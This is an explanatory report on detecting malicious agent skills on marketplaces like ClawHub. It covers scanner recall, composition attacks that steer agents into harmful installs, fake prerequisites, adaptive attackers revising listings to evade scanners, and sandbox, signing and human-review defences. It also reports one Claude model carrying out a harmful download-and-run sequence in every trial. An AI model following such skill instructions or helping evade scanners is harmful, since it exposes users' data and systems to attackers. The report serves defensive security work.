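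That would still be about 8,600 pairs among fewer than 700 skills. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of skills, so the 67,453 skills on ClawHub in May 2026 formed nearly 2.3 billion pairs. A marketplace also can't tell from a new listing which other skills each user has installed.

A risky pair doesn't necessarily cause harm, however. Wang and colleagues explicitly asked three Claude models to download and run a program while a selected pair of skills was available. Haiku 4.5 started the harmful sequence in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, models complied most often when no skills were installed. The model's willingness to follow the request therefore seems to have mattered more than the particular skills. An agent that can already read files and use the network may not need two skills to combine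 those abilities.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that skills can influence each other. In its test cases, one skill's output affected what an agent did with the next. When one skill found a target and another could act on it, harmful outcomes occurred in up to 33.6% of trials, compared with almost none when the agent used either skill alone. In another test, the agent could read an earlier skill's advice as permission, and the share of risky requests it approved rose from 15.7% to 27.0%.

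The researchers also tested what happens when a security skill endorses something the agent is about to install. Most of the five models then completed the harmful installation in more than 80% of trials. A favourable security check can thus cause harm if the agent trusts it too much. These were constructed cases in a simulated environment, so the results don't measure how often such harm happens.

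### Text that is harmful only for some users

The same instructions can be safe for one person and harmful for another. Suppose a company publishes a meeting-notes skill that sends every summary to the company's archive. Its own employees may want that, but an outsider who installs the skill would send summaries of private meetings to a company they don't work for. Trail of Bits considers this dependence on context another structural problem for scanners.

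The missing information is about the user and the computer, so it isn't in the listing. A description can state who the skill is for, but a scanner can't confirm that the person installing it fits. It also can't confirm the author's account of the setting, which is one reason authors can persuade an LLM judge. Several scanners that read the same description work from the same unverified claim.

Legitimate skills can look suspicious. Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's official skills for office documents include a script that makes another program load extra code. Attackers use this technique too, but this script is probably meant to get around a restriction in the isolated environment where Anthropic runs the skills. One part of Cisco's scanner rated the script a medium risk, while the scanner's language model rated it low risk based on the explanation in the file.

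The language model was probably right, but a malicious author could have written the same explanation. The platform could resolve this case by checking who published the skill, but another text scanner would not provide that information.

### Attackers who can try again

The 96% recall in the first example also assumes that attackers don't respond to the scanners. An adaptive attacker can revise a listing after it fails and test it again. If each version independently had a 4% chance of passing both scanners, the chance that at least one version passes would be:

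1 − 0.96ⁿ

Here n is the number of versions. The chance reaches about 50% after 17 versions and 87% after 50. With one scanner, each version has a 20% chance, so the attacker reaches about 49% after three. A second scanner therefore makes the attacker do more work, but a patient attacker still has a good chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, which may help the attacker, because each verdict can guide the next revision. The scanner stays the same until someone updates it, and Trail of Bits argues that this gives attackers unlimited attempts against a fixed target. A platform can count failed uploads and suspend the account, but it can't observe tests that the attacker runs on a private copy of the scanner. Several of the scanners described earlier are programs that anyone can run.

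Attackers who adapt also undermine the assumption that scanners' errors are independent. Two scanners might miss different attacks in a benchmark, where nobody wrote the attacks with both scanners in mind. An attacker who can test against both will keep only the versions of an attack that get past both. The platform then faces attacks that both scanners miss, even if such attacks were rare in the benchmark.

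Tests on fixed collections of attacks overstate robustness for related reasons. The attacks are often public, so developers may have trained scanners on them or on close copies. The collections are also small compared with the number of ways to write an attack. Recall measures the share of these known attacks that a scanner catches, but an attacker needs only one new attack that works. A scanner that does well on the test might still fail against a stronger attempt to defeat it.

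Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The attackers had considerable computing power, and the defences protected models in use instead of screening listings, so the 90% figure can't be applied directly to a marketplace. The gap between the old and new results is still a good reason to distrust a scanner's score on a fixed benchmark.

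Nasr and colleagues also found that stacking several detectors did not solve the problem. They still consider detectors useful because these are relatively easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. This could help considerably on a marketplace, where one campaign may publish hundreds of similar listings. But the scanners have to keep recognising attacks that are already public. The data-stealing skills that Unit 42 found in May used a lure that Koi had described three months earlier.

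## What can a platform add to text screening?

A scanner that reads an uploaded listing can't detect what the files don't contain, such as who owns an email address or what will be on an outside page next week. Platforms can gather some of this information in other ways, or make it less important, by refusing unreadable files, running the listing, verifying its publisher, keeping users on a reviewed version and asking people to settle disputes. Most of the evidence on these measures comes from agent skills. A plain prompt has no extra files to refuse and often nothing to run, but publisher checks, version control and human review could apply to any listing.

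### Refusing files that scanners cannot read

A platform can reject files that no scanner can inspect. ClawHub accepts only approved file types, and excludes archives and compiled programs. Trail of Bits, otherwise a severe critic of marketplaces, says this rules out many attacks without meaningfully limiting what skills can do. The company also submitted a strict mode for Cisco's scanner that disallows files the scanner can't read. These restrictions mainly inconvenience honest authors, who may have to repackage their work.

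Rejecting an upload for its format should not count as judging it malicious, though. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 6% of the findings behind false alarms arose because a scanner couldn't adequately review the skill, for example because some code was missing. A platform has good reason to ask for a new upload in such cases, but the failed review is poor evidence of malicious intent.

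Format limits also don't stop readable text that is deceptive, or harmful material that arrives from elsewhere. The meeting-notes skill is plain text, so it would pass whether or not it was deceptive. In *MalSkillBench*, 607 of the 703 malicious skills (86%) relied on a fake prerequisite that the user or agent had to install first, so the harmful program never went through the upload check. Many of the 703 are copies, so the percentage probably reflects a small number of campaigns.

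### Comparing declared permissions with behaviour

A separate gap is that skills can have undisclosed powers. The skill format has an optional field where authors list tools, but unlike phone permissions, it doesn't restrict the agent to those tools. It lets the agent use them without asking the user, and the agent can still use other tools after asking.

*Beyond Maliciousness* compared this field with what 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP appeared able to do. Of the 6,061 with readable metadata, only 770 (13%) declared any tools. Of those, 59% left out something the skill could do, 39% listed something it didn't need, and some did both. Only 22% had declarations that matched. The field also has no way to declare access to passwords, which a reviewer would particularly want to know about.

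An inaccurate declaration is therefore weak evidence of malice, and scanners that treat it as strong evidence raise false alarms. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 12% of the findings behind false alarms were reports of inaccurate declarations. In 43% of these reports, the declaration really was inaccurate, but the skill was still harmless.

Enforcement would make declarations more useful. *SkillGuard* (2026) proposes a system that works out which permissions an action needs and blocks the action if nobody has granted them. In its example, a document skill declares that it reads files, and the system stops an added script that tries to send data to the web. The agent's software would have to enforce the permissions because the marketplace isn't involved when the skill runs. Skill authors would also have to write accurate declarations, which few do now.

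Enforcement would stop the meeting-notes skill from sending emails if it hadn't declared email access. But a dishonest author could declare that access, just as an honest one would. To distinguish between them, the permission would also have to limit the recipient, for instance to an address the user has entered.

### Running the skill

A platform can run a skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment that doesn't expose real accounts or files. An agent follows the skill's instructions on dummy data while the sandbox records the agent's commands, file changes and network connections. These records can reveal data movement that isn't obvious from the skill's text. ClawHub's process in mid-2026 did not include this step.

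*The Devil Wears Markdown*, from November 2026, is the most direct test of what a sandbox adds. It used 400 malicious and 300 harmless skills. The malicious ones came in equal parts from *MalSkillBench* and a collection by the software company Datadog. A third of the harmless ones also came from *MalSkillBench*, and the rest from a curated public list that nobody had checked for security. The paper used 560 skills for development and held back 140 for the final test, keeping exact duplicates in the same group.

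The comparison included only scanners with public code and rules, and excluded tools aimed mainly at prompt injection. That left Cisco's scanner, Microsoft's OSS-Detect-Backdoor and a large set of rules for YARA, a general pattern-matching tool. The last two were not designed for skills. SkillSpector, SkillScreen and Locate-and-Judge were not tested, so the comparison can't establish whether the new system beats the best existing scanners.

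The new system has three stages:

1. Pattern rules, 58,674 in all, search the files for suspicious features.
2. Claude Opus 4.8 tries out the skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes. It has instructions to skip anything dangerous and record what it skipped and why.
3. A group of language models reads the skill and the evidence from both stages, and gives a verdict with citations.

Fixed rules turn the sandbox evidence into a score from 0 to 100:

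score = min(100, strongest signal + 0.1 × sum of the other signals + bonus)

The bonus adds at most 15 points for independent pieces of evidence. Other signals have a small weight so that many minor findings don't score as high as a serious one. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious.

The researchers also ran the third stage with less evidence, to measure what each source contributed. All results below are for the same 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills:

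| System | Recall | Harmless skills flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 33% | 17 of 60 | 0.42 |
| YARA rules | 91% | 49 of 60 | 0.72 |
| Cisco, no language model | 91% | 33 of 60 | 0.79 |
| Cisco with Qwen3 8B | 85% | 40 of 60 | 0.72 |
| New system, skill text only | 68% | 21 of 60 | 0.70 |
| New system, text and pattern rules | 35% | 3 of 60 | 0.50 |
| New system, text and sandbox | 79% | 5 of 60 | 0.85 |
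| New system, all evidence | 85% | 5 of 60 | 0.89 |

Sandbox evidence helped most, raising recall by 11 percentage points and removing about three quarters of the false alarms. When pattern rules were added alone, the models flagged far too little, but when the rules were combined with sandbox evidence, they helped catch five more malicious skills.

The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less informative. Both systems caught 68 malicious skills when Cisco's used a language model, and the new system raised far fewer false alarms. But the new system used a model with 122 billion parameters for its main decisions, while Cisco's used one with 8 billion. When Cisco's scanner ran without a language model, the researchers counted a skill as flagged if the scanner produced even one alert, which helps explain its high false-positive rate.

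It is also unclear how much of the gain came from running the skills. Opus 4.8 has to read a skill to try it, and its notes on what it refused become part of the evidence. If it refuses a clearly dangerous instruction from the skill's own files, that signal scores at least 85, even though nothing harmful happened. The sandbox stage therefore also provides a second opinion from a strong model. A fairer test would give the final stage Opus 4.8's opinion of the text without a sandbox run.

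One false alarm involved a research tool that used its vendor's installation command and sent an access key to the service it needed. The sandbox score was only 27.5, and the system labelled the installation command harmless in one finding. But it labelled the same behaviour an attack in other findings, so the final verdict was "malicious", with a score of 92.

The system flagged 5 of 60 harmless skills, a false alarm rate of 8.3%, though with so few skills the true rate could be from about 3% to 18%. At the 8.3% rate, on the hypothetical platform with 300 malicious listings among 100,000, it would flag 255 malicious listings and about 8,300 harmless ones, for a precision of 3%. Someone would still need to check the flags even with a sandbox.

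The system is also slow. The final stage took an average of 156 seconds per skill on eight data-centre graphics processors, or about 555 skills a day if it handles them one at a time. ClawHub processes thousands of publishing events a day. Parallel processing would increase the system's daily total. The researchers did not report the time or cost of the first two stages, so the total time and cost are unknown. They also ran each skill only once and did not test adaptive attackers.

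### Why one run is not enough

A sandbox test records only what a skill does under the conditions of that test. The skill may behave differently with a real account, a particular kind of file or a request that the test didn't include. If the meeting-notes skill emailed only summaries of client meetings, a test with a dummy staff meeting would record no email.

*Beyond Maliciousness* shows how much a single run can miss. About half of the skills in the study seemed able to run commands, but the researchers observed only about one in twelve doing so. Some skills contained a setup script that permanently changed the agent's configuration. No instruction mentioned the script, so the agent in the sandbox never ran it.

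More runs help if their conditions differ. Suppose 5% of ordinary sessions trigger the harmful action. The chance of observing it at least once in ten independent sessions is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Repeating the same dummy task ten times would reveal much less, because it would mostly trigger the same behaviour.

Sandboxes can also make a skill look more active than it is. In a smaller part of the study, the researchers compared each run with a control. The agent also ran commands and read environment variables in every control run, so those actions were not evidence about the skill.

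A good sandbox run could distinguish a version of the meeting-notes skill that sends the summary to the dummy address the tester entered from one that sends it to an address the author chose. But an author-chosen address may be legitimate, for example in a skill that a company publishes for its own staff, and the run would record the same behaviour if the address belonged to a thief.

### Verifying publishers and fixing versions

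A user who can't assess a skill may rely on its publisher's name, so platforms have to prevent impersonation. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported that 23 of 1,508 skills on ClawHub had names that falsely suggested OpenClaw or ClawHub had published them. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) treats this as a risk to the AI supply chain. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, removed the skills within two days and added an appeals process for brand names, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*. That brief reports no evidence of malicious code in the skills, but it carries a notice that an AI model wrote it, so its details need confirmation.

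A cryptographic signature gives stronger evidence. The publisher signs the exact files with a secret key, and anyone can check that the holder of that key approved them and that nobody has changed them since. On ClawHub, signing was still a proposal when Koc and colleagues wrote. In its July 2026 documentation, OpenClaw tells users to check a skill's owner, source and version, but does not mention a signature.

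*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes signing a skill's files together with a list of its capabilities, and having the agent's software refuse anything that doesn't match. The software would also reject an older version once it had encountered a newer one, so an attacker couldn't bring back a version with a known flaw.

Signing would help if the author of the meeting-notes skill is honest and a stranger added the outside address. The altered files would fail the signature check unless the stranger also had the author's key. If the author added the address to steal data, the files would pass.

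With pinning, the user or organisation installs one exact version and keeps it until someone approves another. This stops an unreviewed update from adding a recipient to the meeting-notes skill, but it also delays security fixes. Dependencies that aren't pinned can still change. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, 2,871 skills declared a dependency on other software or services, and 99% of them had at least one without a fixed version.

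*Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) proposes *ClosureBound*, a system that would tie each permission to the exact versions of a skill and all its dependencies. If any of them changed, the permission would no longer apply. That would close much of the gap, but frequent updates could lead to frequent approval requests, which users may start to accept without reading.

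### Scanning again after updates

Pinning protects people who already have a skill, while rescans, such as ClawHub's daily ones, protect those who install it later. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) proposes treating every update as a new submission, with fresh checks of its source, dependencies and permissions. The platform could also compare the new version with the approved one, since a newly added email address is much easier to notice in a short list of changes than in a long set of instructions.

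The cost of rescanning depends on the model. At the average costs reported in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, scanning all 67,453 skills in ClawHub's May snapshot once with skill-vetter would cost about $78 using Qwen3.6 and about $34,000 using GPT-5.4. In that study, Qwen3.6 also flagged only 6% of harmless skills, compared with 31% for GPT-5.4, and had nearly the same recall. Organisations can also rescan their own copies with the ClawScan program published on pkg.go.dev.

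Rescans also produce new errors. *Beyond Maliciousness* repeated 89 scans, and 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Most changes involved skills that were already suspect, but two skills went from harmless to flagged. The paper's system applies most increases in severity automatically and holds every decrease for human review. This keeps a random change from clearing a real threat, but false alarms will accumulate unless people review them quickly.

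### Human review of disputed cases

A moderator can investigate what a scanner can't. For example, a moderator could ask the author of the meeting-notes skill who owns the address, or check whether it belongs to a known company. The moderator could also require a version in which users enter their own address. This is probably the best option, because the moderator no longer has to work out what the author intended.

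Reviewers seem to agree more easily about risk than about malice. In *SkillSelect-Serve* (2026), two people independently rated the risk of 120 skills and gave the same level for 95% of them. The two reviewers for Etteib and colleagues still disagreed on a third of the skills their scanner had flagged. The difference is partly because flagged skills are harder to judge than average, but it is probably also easier to assess what a skill could do than why its author wrote it.

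The language model in *SkillSelect-Serve* matched the human risk rating for only 71% of the skills. It gave a medium rating to all six skills that people rated high-risk.

Koc and colleagues suggest that people review cases where scanners disagree. Reviewers would record separate answers about a skill's purpose, privileges, data destinations and other properties, and the platform would derive its verdict from those answers. Their paper describes this as a direction for future work, not a commitment.

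The main obstacle is the labour of manual review. Assuming ten minutes each, reviewing the 25,504 skills that ClawScan labelled suspicious in May would take about 4,250 hours. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious ClawHub skills by hand, but there was not enough time to review everything its detectors had flagged.

A platform therefore has to choose which skills people review, and a model's uncertainty may be a poor guide. The system in *The Devil Wears Markdown* can refer a skill to a person if it is still undecided after three rounds. In the final test, it referred none of the 140 skills, even though it gave 17 wrong verdicts. *Beyond Maliciousness* suggests selecting skills with risky combinations of capabilities instead. Only 397 of its 6,309 skills had access to both passwords and the network, few enough for people to read.

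Reviewers should also read some listings that nobody flagged. The same team read 140 randomly chosen skills that its scanner had cleared and found no missed threats. With 95% confidence, the scanner missed threats in at most about 2.1% of the cleared skills. That could be up to about 125 skills, compared with the 338 it flagged. The researchers work on the scanner they tested, and no outside group has checked the result.

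### Curated collections and public marketplaces

In a curated collection, someone selects the listings and controls who can add or update them. This combines several of the measures above, and keeping the collection small makes careful review practical. Trail of Bits maintains such a collection, and notes that Anthropic lets organisations manage the plugins their members can use. Users get fewer choices and slower updates, and the curator has continuing work. A curated collection may also be insecure, since the curator may select listings for usefulness without checking their security.

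If the user's organisation runs the collection, it could settle the meeting-notes case, because it knows whether the archive address is its own and whether staff should send summaries there. A public marketplace has to make one decision for all its users.

Trail of Bits strongly advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents that do sensitive work. It argues that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills. It thinks organisations should decide which sources to trust rather than leave that decision to automated tools. Its tests support the claim that determined attackers can get past scanners, but they don't measure how often marketplace users install harmful skills.

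Koc and colleagues want to improve public marketplaces by combining different kinds of evidence. They also defend graded verdicts, because many useful skills have considerable power without being malicious, and an allow-or-block verdict would hide this from users. But their comparison of scanners can't show how many attacks the combination stops. Graded verdicts also leave users with a decision that many can't make well.

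Both sides accept that no single scanner should decide whether a skill is safe, that the skill's source and intended setting matter, and that better scanning has some value. OpenClaw tells users that its audits are no guarantee and advises, "Install only content you understand and trust." The two sides still disagree about what to do when a user can't meet that standard. ClawHub offers more evidence and a warning, whereas Trail of Bits would have someone more qualified choose the skills beforehand, at least for sensitive work.
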